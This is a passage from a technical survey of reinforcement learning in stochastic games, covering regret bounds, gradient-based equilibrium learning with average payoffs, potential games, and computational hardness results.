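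The artificial discount changes the value by at most D/H per stage, which adds at most DT/H to the regret. Learning the discounted game adds about D√(SAHT). If H grows like T^(1/3), both terms grow like T^(2/3), and so does the bound on the expected regret. Cravic and colleagues took the artificial discount from *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019), which uses it for a single learner without an opponent. In that setting, the T^(2/3) bound also holds with high probability.

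With an opponent, the high-probability bound grows like T^(3/4). The learner now has to randomise, so the table's overestimate for the profile actually played may exceed the average for that state. These random differences cancel in expectation, but they can add up in a single run. Cravic and colleagues could only bound each difference by about H, because a weak opponent may lead play to states where the estimates are still poor. Their bound for the total is therefore of order H√T. Balancing this against the T/H term requires H to grow like T^(1/4), which makes both terms of order T^(3/4). The H√T term reflects what they could prove, so the algorithm may do better in practice.

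If we ignore constants and the other quantities, then for T = 1,000,000 stages and H = 100, T/H and √(HT) are both 10,000, but H√T is 100,000. If H is lowered to about 32, H√T and T/H are both about 32,000. The user must therefore decide in advance which guarantee to aim for.

### Comparing the guarantees

In the table, T is the number of stages, S the number of states, A the number of action profiles, D the bound on travel times in the relevant condition, and B the bound on the span of the bias function. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and gives only the fastest-growing term for DONQ-learning.

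| Algorithm | Condition | Order of the regret | Form of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSG | Finite diameter | (DS²AT²)^(1/3) | High probability, in every game |
| UCSG | Stronger condition | D³S⁵A + DS√(AT) | High probability, in every game |
| PSRL-ZSG | Finite diameter | BS√(AT) | Expectation, averaged over a prior |
| DONQ-learning | Finite diameter, known D | D(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Expectation, in every game |
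| DONQ-learning | Finite diameter, known D | √D × T^(3/4) | High probability, in every game |

At T = 1,000,000, √T is 1,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, or 0.001, 0.01 and about 0.032 per stage. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because even with a single player, regret in the hardest games is at least of order √(DSAT).

The exponents determine which expression is smaller in long runs, but the other factors can reverse the order in shorter ones. With D = B = S = 10 and A = 4, the expression for PSRL-ZSG is 200,000 at a million stages, while the one for UCSG under finite diameter is 159,000. The PSRL-ZSG expression is smaller only after four million stages.

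A high-probability guarantee in every game is the most informative of the three forms. If it fails with probability at most 1/T and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the failures add at most 1 to the expected regret, so it also gives a bound in expectation. A bound that holds in every game also holds on average over any prior. Neither converse holds. An expected regret of 10,000 can mean 40,000 in half of all runs and −20,000 in the other half, and a single run may give either. PSRL-ZSG thus has the best growth rate under finite diameter, but its bound does not imply that a learner can achieve √T regret in each such game. UCSG achieves √T in each game only under the stronger condition.

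### When the best reply is out of reach

A learner can have no regret against the value and still fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In the game where the learner receives 1 if both players choose the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise, the value is 1/2. If the opponent always chooses heads, a learner who tosses a fair coin at every stage gets 1/2 per stage on average and has no expected regret against the value, but could get 1 per stage by always choosing heads.

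The best reply is a reasonable benchmark if the opponent never changes strategy. Jafarnia Jahromi and colleagues note that a stationary opponent is part of the environment, so the learner can use a single-player algorithm, with regret of order √T. For an opponent who changes strategy, Cravic and colleagues describe two versions of this benchmark. One compares the learner with the best reply to the opponent's current strategy at each stage, and the other with the best single strategy in hindsight. They report that sublinear regret is not achievable against either, even in finite-horizon games, so they use the value of the game as the benchmark instead.

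The second version has a lower bound on regret for games that restart after L stages when the learner does not see the opponent's actions. The proof in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) uses a hidden sequence of L two-way choices, like the combination of a lock. A learner who follows the whole sequence receives a slightly higher expected payoff at the end of the episode. The transitions change between episodes so that the intermediate states reveal nothing about the sequence, and the learner has to try complete sequences. The regret after K episodes is therefore at least of the order of √(2^L × K) or K, whichever is smaller, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) recall in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*. With L = 20 there are about a million sequences, and the regret can still be proportional to K after a million episodes.

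For average payoffs, Mannor and Shimkin (2003), in *The Empirical Bayes Envelope and Regret Minimization in Competitive Markov Decision Processes*, define a benchmark as what the best reply would earn against the stationary opponent strategy that matches the observed frequencies of states and actions. They assume that play keeps returning to some fixed state whatever strategies the players use. In a technical report, *The Empirical Bayes Envelope and Regret Minimization in Stochastic Games*, they state that this benchmark cannot be attained in general, although learners can attain it in repeated matrix games.

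A small example shows how it can fail. The learner does jobs for a client, the opponent. A quick job takes one stage and a careful job takes two. The client chooses to be lenient or strict at the start of each job. A lenient client pays 1 for either kind of job, while a strict one pays 0.4 for a careful job and nothing for a quick one. The learner can secure 0.2 per stage, the value of the game, by always doing careful jobs.

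Suppose the client is strict for the first N stages. The best reply to this record earns 0.2 per stage, so the learner must do nearly every job carefully to match that. The client is then lenient for the next N stages. The learner does best to switch to quick jobs, which earn 1 per stage and bring its average over the 2N stages to 0.6.

But the record now contains N/2 jobs with a strict client and N with a lenient one. Against a client who is lenient with probability 2/3 on each job, quick jobs would earn 0.667 per stage, so the learner is 0.067 behind the benchmark. Continuing to do some careful jobs in the second half would widen the gap. A learner who had done quick jobs from the start would have met the benchmark after 2N stages, with both at 0.5, but would have been 0.2 behind after N stages. The client can repeat the switch after a much longer strict spell, so the learner keeps falling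 behind.

In a repeated matrix game, the best-reply payoff is the maximum of linear functions of the opponent's action frequencies, so it is convex. The benchmark for the whole record is therefore never above the average of the benchmarks for its two parts. In the example, the strict half supplies half of the stages but only a third of the jobs, because the learner's choices affect how often the client has to decide. This dependence of the record on the learner's strategy also prevents no-regret arguments from carrying over from matrix games.

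Mannor and Shimkin lower the benchmark just enough to make it convex and prove that the learner can attain this lowered benchmark. In the example, it is at most 0.6, the average of 0.2 and 1, after 2N stages. The lowered benchmark is never below the value of the game, and in irreducible games it is above the value whenever the opponent's frequencies differ from those of a worst-case strategy. The learner can therefore profit from a weak opponent, though not always as much as by playing the best reply. If the opponent alone influences the transitions, the original benchmark is already attainable.

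### Results from 2026

Several papers from 2026 improve on related results, but none replaces the average-payoff bounds in the table. For games that restart, Liu, Luo and colleagues propose a benchmark between the value of the game and the payoff of the best reply. It is the value the game would have if, in each state, the opponent could use only the action probabilities they used there in at least one episode. This equals the payoff of the best reply if the opponent never changes strategy, and is closer to the ordinary value if the opponent has used many different strategies.

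In February, they achieved worst-case regret of order K^(2/3) against this benchmark for a learner who does not see the opponent's actions. Their November paper, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, reduced this to √K, the best possible growth rate. They also showed why the earlier type of algorithm, run with a fixed setting, cannot reach that rate. Suppose the opponent causes no losses in a state for 990,000 episodes, then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average for that state never exceeds 0.01, so decisions at earlier states rely on estimates that are far too low. Giving recent episodes more weight corrects this faster but makes the estimates noisier.

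The new algorithm instead keeps a list of up to (LK + 1)^S candidate tables of future losses and learns which ones to trust. With 20 states and 1,000 episodes of 10 stages each, that is about 10⁸⁰ tables, so the result shows what a learner can achieve in principle but does not give a practical method.

Other papers use posterior sampling in different settings. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) covers an arbitrary opponent in games that restart, and needs no condition on the diameter. Its proof relies on the sampled and true games having the same distribution, a property that depends only on the learner's own algorithm. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) studies games with quadratic costs and measures regret against T times the game value, the same benchmark used for the three algorithms here.

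*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) studies repeated games whose players remember the last M rounds. It treats those rounds as the state of a stochastic game with average losses. With two actions per player and M = 5, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 states. With this formulation, the learner can minimise a stronger form of regret, provided the opponent changes strategy slowly.

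## Learning an equilibrium by following payoff gradients

The regret guarantees for zero-sum games protect one learner against any opponent, but they do not show where play goes when several players learn at once. Zhang and Mu study this question for average payoffs, with any number of players and general payoffs. Each player uses a stationary strategy and repeatedly adjusts it slightly in the direction that raises their own average payoff. That direction is the gradient, the list of slopes of the payoff with respect to each action probability. These slopes must exist and not change too abruptly. The method leads to an equilibrium only if a player who finds no upward slope has no better strategy.

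### The mixing assumption

Zhang and Mu assume that play forgets its starting state at a minimum rate, whatever stationary strategies the players use. Let w and w′ be two sets of probabilities for the current state, and let ‖w − w′‖ be the sum of the absolute differences between them. If P is the transition matrix under some profile of stationary strategies, then

‖wP − w′P‖ ≤ e^(−1/τ) ‖w − w′‖,

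with the same number τ for every profile. After t stages, the effect of the starting state has shrunk by a factor of at least e^(t/τ), so τ is a bound on the mixing time.

In the machine example, the machine breaks with probability b and its owner repairs it with probability x. The probability that it is good at the next stage is 1 − b if it is good now and x if it is broken now, so each stage multiplies the size of any initial difference in this probability by |1 − b − x|. With b = 0.1, this factor is at most 0.9, which gives τ = 9.5. With b = 0.01, it can be as high as 0.99, which gives τ = 99.5.

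The assumption makes it possible to define an advantage function. The advantage of an action profile a in state s is the expected payoff minus the long-run average, summed over all stages, when play starts with a in s and then follows the given strategies. It resembles the bias function, but also fixes the first actions. The sum is finite because the expected payoff approaches the average at the rate e^(−t/τ). If payoffs lie between 0 and M, Zhang and Mu bound the size of the advantage by 2M/(1 − e^(−1/τ)). This bound is 20 for the machine with b = 0.1 and 200 with b = 0.01.

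### The gradient formula

Let Āᵢ(s, a) be player i's advantage from action a in state s, averaged over the other players' actions. Write πᵢ(a | s) for the probability that player i chooses a in s, and p(s) for the stationary probability of s. Zhang and Mu prove that

∂Vᵢ/∂πᵢ(a | s) = p(s) × Āᵢ(s, a).

Changing strategy also changes the stationary distribution, but the formula needs no separate term for this because the advantage already includes the effect on future states. Action probabilities add up to 1, so a player can raise one only by lowering another. The effect on the player's average payoff therefore depends on the difference between the two actions' advantages.

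Suppose two owners share the machine and each receives 1 when it is good. Repairing it takes both of them, so if they try with probabilities p and q, the repair probability is x = pq. With b = 0.1 and p = q = 0.5, the machine is broken at 28.6% of stages. When it is broken, the first owner's advantage is −1.33 from trying and −2.76 from waiting. Both are negative because a broken machine is worse than average. Multiplying their difference, 1.43, by the 0.286 share of broken stages gives a slope of 0.408.

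Differentiating the average payoff pq/(pq + b) directly gives the same result:

qb/(pq + b)² = 0.05/0.1225 = 0.408.

If q = 0, the slope is 0 for every p, since one owner cannot repair the machine alone. Two owners who always wait are therefore in equilibrium and average 0, although they would average 0.909 if both always tried.

### How quickly the slope can change

A player who steps along the gradient relies on the gradient changing little during the step. Zhang and Mu prove that the gradient is Lipschitz continuous, which means it changes between any two profiles by at most a constant times the distance between them. The constant depends heavily on the mixing time.

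To see this in the machine, suppose the second owner always tries, so that x = p. The slope is b/(x + b)², and the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is −2b/(x + b)³. At x = 0 the size of the curvature is 2/b².

| Breakdown probability b | Mixing time τ | Slope at x = 0 | Size of curvature at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 999.5 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |

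When mixing is ten times slower, the curvature is a hundred times larger. With b = 0.01, the slope falls from 100 to 25 as x rises from 0 to 0.01, so a player has to take very small steps near x = 0. The constants in Zhang and Mu's proof also grow like τ², and they contain the factor 2ᴺ − 1, where N is the number of players. At b = 0 the average payoff jumps, so no constant is large enough.

Discounting limits the curvature even in that case, whereas a bound for the average payoff can come only from the transitions. If the machine never breaks again after a repair, its rescaled discounted payoff from the broken state is x/(x + c), which is the formula for the average payoff with c = (1 − γ)/γ in place of b. With γ = 0.99, the curvature at x = 0 is about 19,600.

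### When a flat payoff means an equilibrium

A function can be flat at a point that is not its maximum. To rule this out, one needs a property called gradient dominance: the most that player i can gain by any change of strategy is at most C times the steepest initial slope,

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ C × max ⟨∇ᵢVᵢ(π), π̄ᵢ − πᵢ⟩.

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and the maximum is over all stationary strategies π̄ᵢ. The angle brackets give the payoff's initial rate of change as player i moves from πᵢ towards π̄ᵢ. The mismatch coefficient C is the largest factor by which the stationary probability of a state can differ between two profiles.

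The stay-or-move game with a failure probability of 0.01 shows where C comes from. A player who stays on the left and moves from the right averages 0.99, and one who always stays averages 1. Switching to always staying therefore gains 0.01, but the initial slope is only 0.0002, because the player is on the right at just 1% of stages. A player who always stays is on the right at half of stages, which is 50 times as often, and multiplying the slope by 50 gives the full gain of 0.01.

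Zhang and Mu state a stronger inequality, without the maximum, in which the slope is taken towards the same strategy πᵢ′ that appears on the left-hand side. This version fails in the same game. Staying on the right and moving from the left also averages 0.99, so switching to that strategy gains 0, but the payoff initially falls as the player shifts towards it, with a slope of −1.96. Their proof multiplies each state's contribution by C, which is valid only if no contribution is negative. The weaker inequality is enough for their next theorem, and its counterpart for potential games appears in *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024).

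By that theorem, a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player's payoff slopes upward in any permitted direction. Zhang and Mu's definition of equilibrium considers only stationary deviations. Allowing other deviations would not change which profiles are equilibria, because a player facing fixed stationary strategies has a one-player problem, which has an optimal stationary strategy. Their analysis does not cover equilibria that rely on threats.

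The theorem needs C to be finite. Zhang and Mu assume this separately because the mixing assumption doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a player at home can stay there for a payoff of 0.4 or travel to a market for 0. At the market, the player earns 1 by working or 0 by idling, and in either case returns home with probability 1/2. This game satisfies the mixing assumption. A player who always stays at home, and would idle at the market, averages 0.4. Planning to work at the market instead doesn't change this average, because the player is never there. Occasional travel lowers it, because the player would idle on arrival. The payoff therefore has no upward slope at this strategy, even though always travelling and working would average 0.667.

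With discounting, the players can avoid this trap by starting in every state with positive probability. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, note that the discounted weight of a state is at least 1 − γ times its starting probability. If γ = 0.99 and play is equally likely to start at home or at the market, the market gets at least 0.5% of the weight, so the payoff rises with the probability of working there. In a long-run average, the first period has no weight, so the starting probabilities can't help.

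*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends the equivalence between flat points and equilibria to discounted games with more general objectives, such as imitating an expert or covering an area evenly. The paper also uses this equivalence to prove that equilibria exist. Taking a small step along the gradient and then moving to the nearest valid strategy profile defines a continuous map from the set of strategy profiles to itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this map has a fixed point, and every fixed point is an equilibrium. The same argument applies to average payoffs under Zhang and Mu's assumptions.

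### Estimating the gradient from payoffs

The players can't use the gradient formula directly, because they know neither the transition probabilities nor each other's strategies. Zhang and Mu's algorithm needs only each player's own payoffs. In period t, every player does the following:

1. Draw a random direction z and shift the current strategy by a small distance δₜ in that direction, with a correction that keeps all probabilities valid.
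2. Play the shifted strategy for Tₜ stages, so that the state probabilities come close to the stationary distribution.
3. Take a single payoff at the end of this time and multiply it by z and by d/δₜ, where d is the number of probabilities that the player can choose freely. This is the gradient estimate.
4. Add ηₜ times the estimate to a running list of scores, one for each action in each state, and turn the scores into a new strategy. For example, the probability of each action can be proportional to e raised to its score.

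A slope estimate from a single payoff is about right on average but very noisy. Suppose one owner of the shared machine tries with probability p = 0.5 and uses δ = 0.1, while the other keeps q = 0.5. The first owner shifts p to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability. In the long run, the machine is good at 75% of stages when p = 0.6 and at 66.7% when p = 0.4. If the machine is good when the owner takes the payoff, the estimate is 10 after an upward shift and −10 after a downward one. If it is broken, the estimate is 0. The expected estimate is 0.417, close to the true slope of 0.408, but the owner would have to average about 7,000 estimates to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

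The payoff is also slightly biased, because the state probabilities haven't fully settled. With S states and payoffs between 0 and M, Zhang and Mu bound this bias by S × M × e^(−Tₜ/τ). When b = 0.1, the bound is about 0.01 after 50 stages. Dividing by δ = 0.1 turns this into an error of up to 0.1 in the slope. If b were 0.01, the owners would have to wait 524 stages for the same accuracy.

Both ηₜ and δₜ must shrink to 0, at rates that satisfy four conditions:

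- The sum of ηₜ is infinite, so that the players can get as far as they need to.
- The sum of ηₜδₜ is finite, which limits the error from shifting the strategies.
- The sum of (ηₜ/δₜ)² is finite, which limits the random noise.
- The sum of (ηₜ/δₜ)e^(−Tₜ/τ) is finite, which limits the error from unsettled state probabilities.

The second and third conditions have to be balanced, because a smaller shift reduces the bias but magnifies the noise. Zhang and Mu suggest ηₜ = 1/t, δₜ = 1/t^(1/3) and Tₜ ≈ √t. With these settings the players don't need to know τ, but they discard most of what they observe. In the first million stages, each player uses only about 13,000 payoffs.

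### The convergence theorem and its reach

The theorem relies on stability. An equilibrium π* is globally neutrally stable if, for every profile π,

Σ ⟨∇ᵢVᵢ(π), πᵢ − πᵢ*⟩ ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the players. In other words, the players' gradients taken together never point away from π*. The equilibrium is globally variationally stable if, in addition, the sum is 0 only when π is itself an equilibrium. Zhang and Mu prove that if every equilibrium is neutrally stable and at least one is variationally stable, play converges to an equilibrium with probability 1.

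The proof tracks a measure of distance from a stable equilibrium. Stability ensures that steps along the true gradient never increase this distance to first order, and the conditions on ηₜ, δₜ and Tₜ keep the total error finite. The distance therefore approaches a limit. If play stayed away from all equilibria, variational stability would reduce the distance by an infinite total amount, which is impossible.

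The mixing assumption already excludes many games. It requires the difference between any two starting points to shrink at every stage, so any two states must have a possible next state in common. Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on a large board and sometimes slips, so it can eventually reach any square from any other. Its position may well have a unique stationary distribution, but the assumption fails because opposite corners have no next square in common. The assumption also fails in every game with two or more absorbing states, such as the Big Match.

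Stability is a further restriction, and even the game between the two fishing boats fails it, although it satisfies the mixing assumption because every transition has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If both boats fish hard when the stock is full and lightly when it is poor, each averages 2. A boat that also fished hard on a poor stock would average 2.07, and one that always fished lightly would average 1.93. Both gradients point towards harder fishing, and the sum in the stability condition is 0.11, so the equilibrium in which both boats always fish lightly is not neutrally stable.

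The boats also have other equilibria. In one, each fishes hard half the time when the stock is full and always lightly when it is poor. Each then averages 2.25, and neither can change its own average by switching strategy. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the boats, though the algorithm might still work for them.

Zero-sum games can fail the stability condition in a different way. When one player tries to match the other's side of a coin and the other tries to avoid a match, the sum in the condition is 0 for every profile, so following exact gradients leads them around the equilibrium instead of towards it. The theorem does cover strictly monotone games, in which the players' gradients, taken together, always push two different profiles closer to each other. Even for these games, it gives no rate of convergence, so the players can't use it to predict how close they will be to the equilibrium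 after a million stages. Zhang and Mu leave open the case of zero-sum games, and whether play that starts near an equilibrium is likely to converge to it.

### Potential games

Convergence results for another class of games, Markov potential games, include rates. In these games, whenever one player changes strategy, that player's payoff and a single function Φ of the strategy profile change by the same amount. The shared machine is an example, with the common payoff as Φ. The players' separate gradient steps together amount to gradient ascent on Φ, so convergence doesn't require the equilibria to be stable in Zhang and Mu's sense. The equilibrium in which nobody tries to repair the machine isn't neutrally stable, but owners who start with p = q = 0.5 move away from it.

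*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with discounted payoffs, players who have exact gradients reach an ε-equilibrium within O(1/ε²) steps. For players who must estimate gradients from play, the paper treats discounting as random stopping, so a player can add up the payoffs until play stops and get an unbiased estimate. The average payoff has no such stopping point, so players have to choose how long to wait and accept some bias.

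Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Policy Gradient Methods for Average-Reward Markov Potential Games*, obtain the same order, 1/ε², for average payoffs. They assume only that, under every stationary profile, play can get from each state to every other and is not periodic. It may therefore take several stages before the influence of the starting state begins to fade, as it does for the robot on the board. They guarantee that at least one of the profiles the method passes through is an ε-equilibrium.

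Their bounds show the effect of slow mixing more precisely. Let κ₀ be the largest value of 1/(1 − |λ|), where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. For the machine, κ₀ is 1/b. The bound on how fast the gradient changes contains κ₀², while the corresponding bound for discounted payoffs contains 1/(1 − γ)³. Multiplying discounted totals by 1 − γ, to put them on the same scale as the average, reduces that factor to 1/(1 − γ)². The unscaled discounted bound has the same form as the one in *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*, which is proportional to (1 − κ)/κ³, with κ in place of 1 − γ.

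In Cheng and colleagues' method, players who have to estimate the gradient keep their strategies fixed while they gather data from one continuous run of play. Each player first estimates the average payoff. The player then subtracts this estimate from each payoff and adds up the differences over each of many short segments, which approximates the advantage of the segment's first action. This method uses far more of the observed payoffs than Zhang and Mu's. The number of stages needed is of order 1/ε⁵, but the bound also contains κ₀⁹, so the bound becomes a billion times larger when mixing is ten times slower.

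| Work | Payoffs | Steps with exact gradients | Samples with estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Discounted | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ |
| Ding and colleagues | Discounted | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁵ |
| Cheng and colleagues | Average | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁵ |
| Barakat and colleagues | Discounted, general objectives | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁵ |

The table leaves out all other factors, and the entries in the last column are based on different sampling methods. Cheng and colleagues report mistakes in the proof behind the 1/ε⁶ entry. In terms of ε alone, the average payoff is no harder here than the discounted one. The extra difficulty comes from the assumption about the transitions and from the constants.

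In simulations with 100 states and three players, Cheng and colleagues found that all three of their gradient methods slowed down when some states were rarely visited. The plain gradient method slows down most because it multiplies each advantage by the state's stationary probability. The other two methods leave that factor out, so players also correct their behaviour in rare states, and the bounds for these methods grow more slowly with the number of states.

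### Players with separate chains

A potential function is a strong requirement. *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2022) instead restricts the transitions. Each player has their own state, which only that player's actions affect, but payoffs depend on everyone's states and actions. In one application, each household manages its own battery, and the price of electricity depends on total demand.

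This structure restores the linearity that stochastic games usually lack. Suppose two owners each have a machine. An owner with a good machine earns 2 if the other machine is broken and 1 if both are good. If the machines are good at fractions g₁ and g₂ of all stages, the first owner averages g₁(2 − g₂), which is linear in g₁. This average is still not linear in the repair probability. With b = 0.1, an owner who always repairs would have to lower the repair probability from 1 to 0.083 to halve the fraction of stages at which the machine is good, whereas linearity would give 0.5.

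In general, each player chooses an occupancy measure, which lists the long-run fraction of stages at which each action occurs in each state. The possible measures satisfy linear constraints, as in the linear program for a single player. The stochastic game then becomes a one-shot game with payoffs linear in each player's own measure. This change of variables fails for the shared machine because the repair probability pq links the two players' constraints.

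Linearity doesn't make equilibria easy to find. If every player has only one state, the game is an ordinary matrix game, and computing a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game is hard in general. Etesami therefore proves a weaker result for arbitrary payoffs, that no player could gain much, averaged over all episodes, by switching to a fixed strategy. Players can meet this criterion without ever being near an equilibrium. If the players in the coin-matching game cycle through all four combinations of heads and tails, no fixed choice would have earned either of them more, but at every stage one of them could have gained 1 by switching.

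Etesami proves a stronger result for socially concave games, in which some weighted sum of the payoffs is concave and each player's payoff is convex in the others' choices. In these games, the time-averaged strategies form an ε-equilibrium after a polynomial number of episodes. Two-player zero-sum games with separate chains belong to this class, although Zhang and Mu's theorem does not cover them in general. Etesami makes the same one-stage mixing assumption as Zhang and Mu, but applies it to each player's own chain.

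The work above assumes that players know their own transition probabilities. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) removes that requirement by having each player maintain a confidence set for these probabilities, much as UCSG does. The averaged guarantee still holds after polynomially many episodes, and the bound again contains a factor of about τ². The bound depends on the sum of the players' numbers of states rather than the product, which for ten players with ten states each means 100 rather than ten billion. If a variationally stable equilibrium exists, play also converges to an approximate equilibrium, though the result again gives no rate.

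For discounted payoffs, *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies games that have only an approximate potential function. The players can update their strategies after every stage instead of holding them fixed while play settles. Apart from errors due to the approximation, the average gain from deviating then shrinks like T^(−2/15) over T stages, compared with T^(−1/4) if the players hold their strategies fixed while sampling. Ignoring constants, reducing this gain to 0.1 takes about 32 million stages in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' bounds for average payoffs, these bounds contain no mismatch coefficient.

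## Why most learning results use discounting or a deadline

Researchers have proved some guarantees for learning with average payoffs, but far more for other payoff models. Zhang and Mu write that most work on learning in stochastic games concerns finite-horizon or discounted payoffs, with less on random stopping and average payoffs. They cite two works for each of the first two models and one for each of the others. Nobody seems to have systematically counted learning results by payoff model, so the evidence comes from how researchers describe their field and which models recent papers use.

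### What recent papers study

In a robust game, the players know only a set of possible transition probabilities, and each player plans for the worst of them. Roch and Wang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, call the literature on these games "overwhelmingly concentrated" on finite-horizon and discounted payoffs. They cite seven works on finite-horizon payoffs, two on discounted payoffs and none on average payoffs.

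In *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) compare 13 learning algorithms for ordinary zero-sum games, all designed for games that restart after a fixed number of stages. They mention Wei and colleagues' work on average payoffs only as an example of a strong assumption about reaching states. Their own algorithm is also for games that restart, so they had reason to compare similar ones.

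Three papers from 2026 also use discounting or games that restart. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, use discounted payoffs, and their review of earlier learning methods does not discuss average payoffs. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) also uses discounting, although its algorithm must work for a learning period of unknown length. Yifen Mu co-wrote the 2024 paper on average payoffs, but her later paper with Chen and Jia, *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026), uses games that restart.

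Researchers, notably Etesami, still study long-run average payoffs. These examples support Zhang and Mu's claim, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how large the imbalance is.

### Is the average harder to compute?

Average-payoff games might be harder to solve even for players who know all the payoffs and transition probabilities. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Four classes matter here:

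- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- FNP^NP contains the search problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time with the help of a solver for NP problems, which are yes-or-no questions with quickly checkable proofs of "yes".
- PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to finding an end of a path in a directed graph too large to list. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game is one of the hardest problems in this class.
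- UEOPL contains the search problems that reduce to following a single path to its end, with some quantity rising at every step.

Every problem in UEOPL is also in PPAD, and every problem in PPAD is also in FNP^NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the hardest problems in PPAD.

For zero-sum games, Hansen and colleagues report that computing the exact value is in PSPACE with either discounted or average payoffs. For approximating the value, the best known results are UEOPL with discounted payoffs and FNP^NP with average payoffs. This gap suggests that average payoffs are harder but doesn't prove it, because someone may still find a better algorithm.

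The difference also matters less for learning with a fixed discount factor γ, because Shapley's method already approximates the value in polynomial time. The UEOPL result is useful when γ may be so close to 1 that 1/(1 − γ) is extremely large. Some average-payoff games may need such a γ for their discounted values to come close to the average value.

With general payoffs, finite-horizon, discounted and average-payoff games share much of the difficulty. A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state, so finding an equilibrium of a stochastic game is at least as hard as finding one of a matrix game. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) shows that finding an equilibrium of a finite-horizon game, or a stationary equilibrium of a discounted game, is no harder in the sense that the problem stays in PPAD. The same holds for finding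 an approximate stationary equilibrium with average payoffs if the mixing time is at most polynomial in the size of the game.

Without such a condition, an average-payoff game may have no stationary equilibrium, as in Sorin's variant of the Big Match. Designers of learning algorithms can avoid this problem by using discounted payoffs.

A deadline has a further advantage in games where only one player has a choice in each state. Backward induction finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, because the player choosing at each step just has to pick the best action. Jin and colleagues prove that finding a stationary equilibrium of the discounted version is PPAD-hard, even when the discount factor γ is fixed. The difficulty comes from requiring stationary strategies, because if strategies may depend on the stage number, a polynomial-time algorithm can again find an approximate equilibrium, as long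 as 1/(1 − γ) is not too large.

### Independent learning is hard even with a deadline

In matrix games, players who learn independently can all keep their regret low with fast algorithms. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, prove that this fails in finite-horizon stochastic games, even if the algorithm's designer knows the whole game. If some problems in PPAD cannot be solved in polynomial time, then no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees low regret to both players of every two-player game when they use Markov strategies. The same holds for three players with history-dependent strategies, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve these problems in polynomial time either.

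Their proof turns a fast learning algorithm into a fast way of finding Nash equilibria:

1. Suppose every player has low regret over a polynomial number of episodes. If we pick one of these episodes at random and use the strategies from it, the result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.
2. This equilibrium is a mixture of only a few strategy profiles, and within each profile the players randomise independently.
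3. Foster and colleagues construct a stochastic game from any two-player matrix game in such a way that any equilibrium of this form reveals an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game.
4. A fast learning algorithm would therefore solve a problem that probably has no fast solution.

Foster and colleagues prove that if the players do not know the game, the number of episodes must grow exponentially with the number of players, even with unlimited computing power.

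Yorulmaz and colleagues prove a related hardness result for every fixed discount factor. Average-payoff games are probably hard too, because we can turn a finite-horizon game into one by sending play back to the start after the last stage. Computational hardness therefore explains why learning in stochastic games is difficult, but little of why researchers prefer deadlines and discounts.

### What a deadline or discount provides

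A restart ends the losses from any mistake, so the algorithms in Li and colleagues' comparison need no assumption about reaching states. Cravic and colleagues, however, need to assume a finite diameter.

An average-payoff learner can imitate episodes by keeping the same strategy for a while, but each period starts in the state where the last one ended. Etesami (2026) explains in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* that such periods separate estimation from optimisation. The players first collect data while the state probabilities are nearly stationary, then change their strategies. If they change strategy at every stage, the stationary distribution moves while they are trying to measure payoffs, and each observation depends on earlier ones.

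Etesami nevertheless proves a guarantee for players who change strategy at every stage. The proof compares actual play with hypothetical play in which the strategies are held fixed for a short time. Suppose a strategy moves by at most 0.0001 per stage and past play has little effect after about 100 stages. Over those 100 stages the strategy moves by at most 0.01, so play with fixed strategies is a good approximation.

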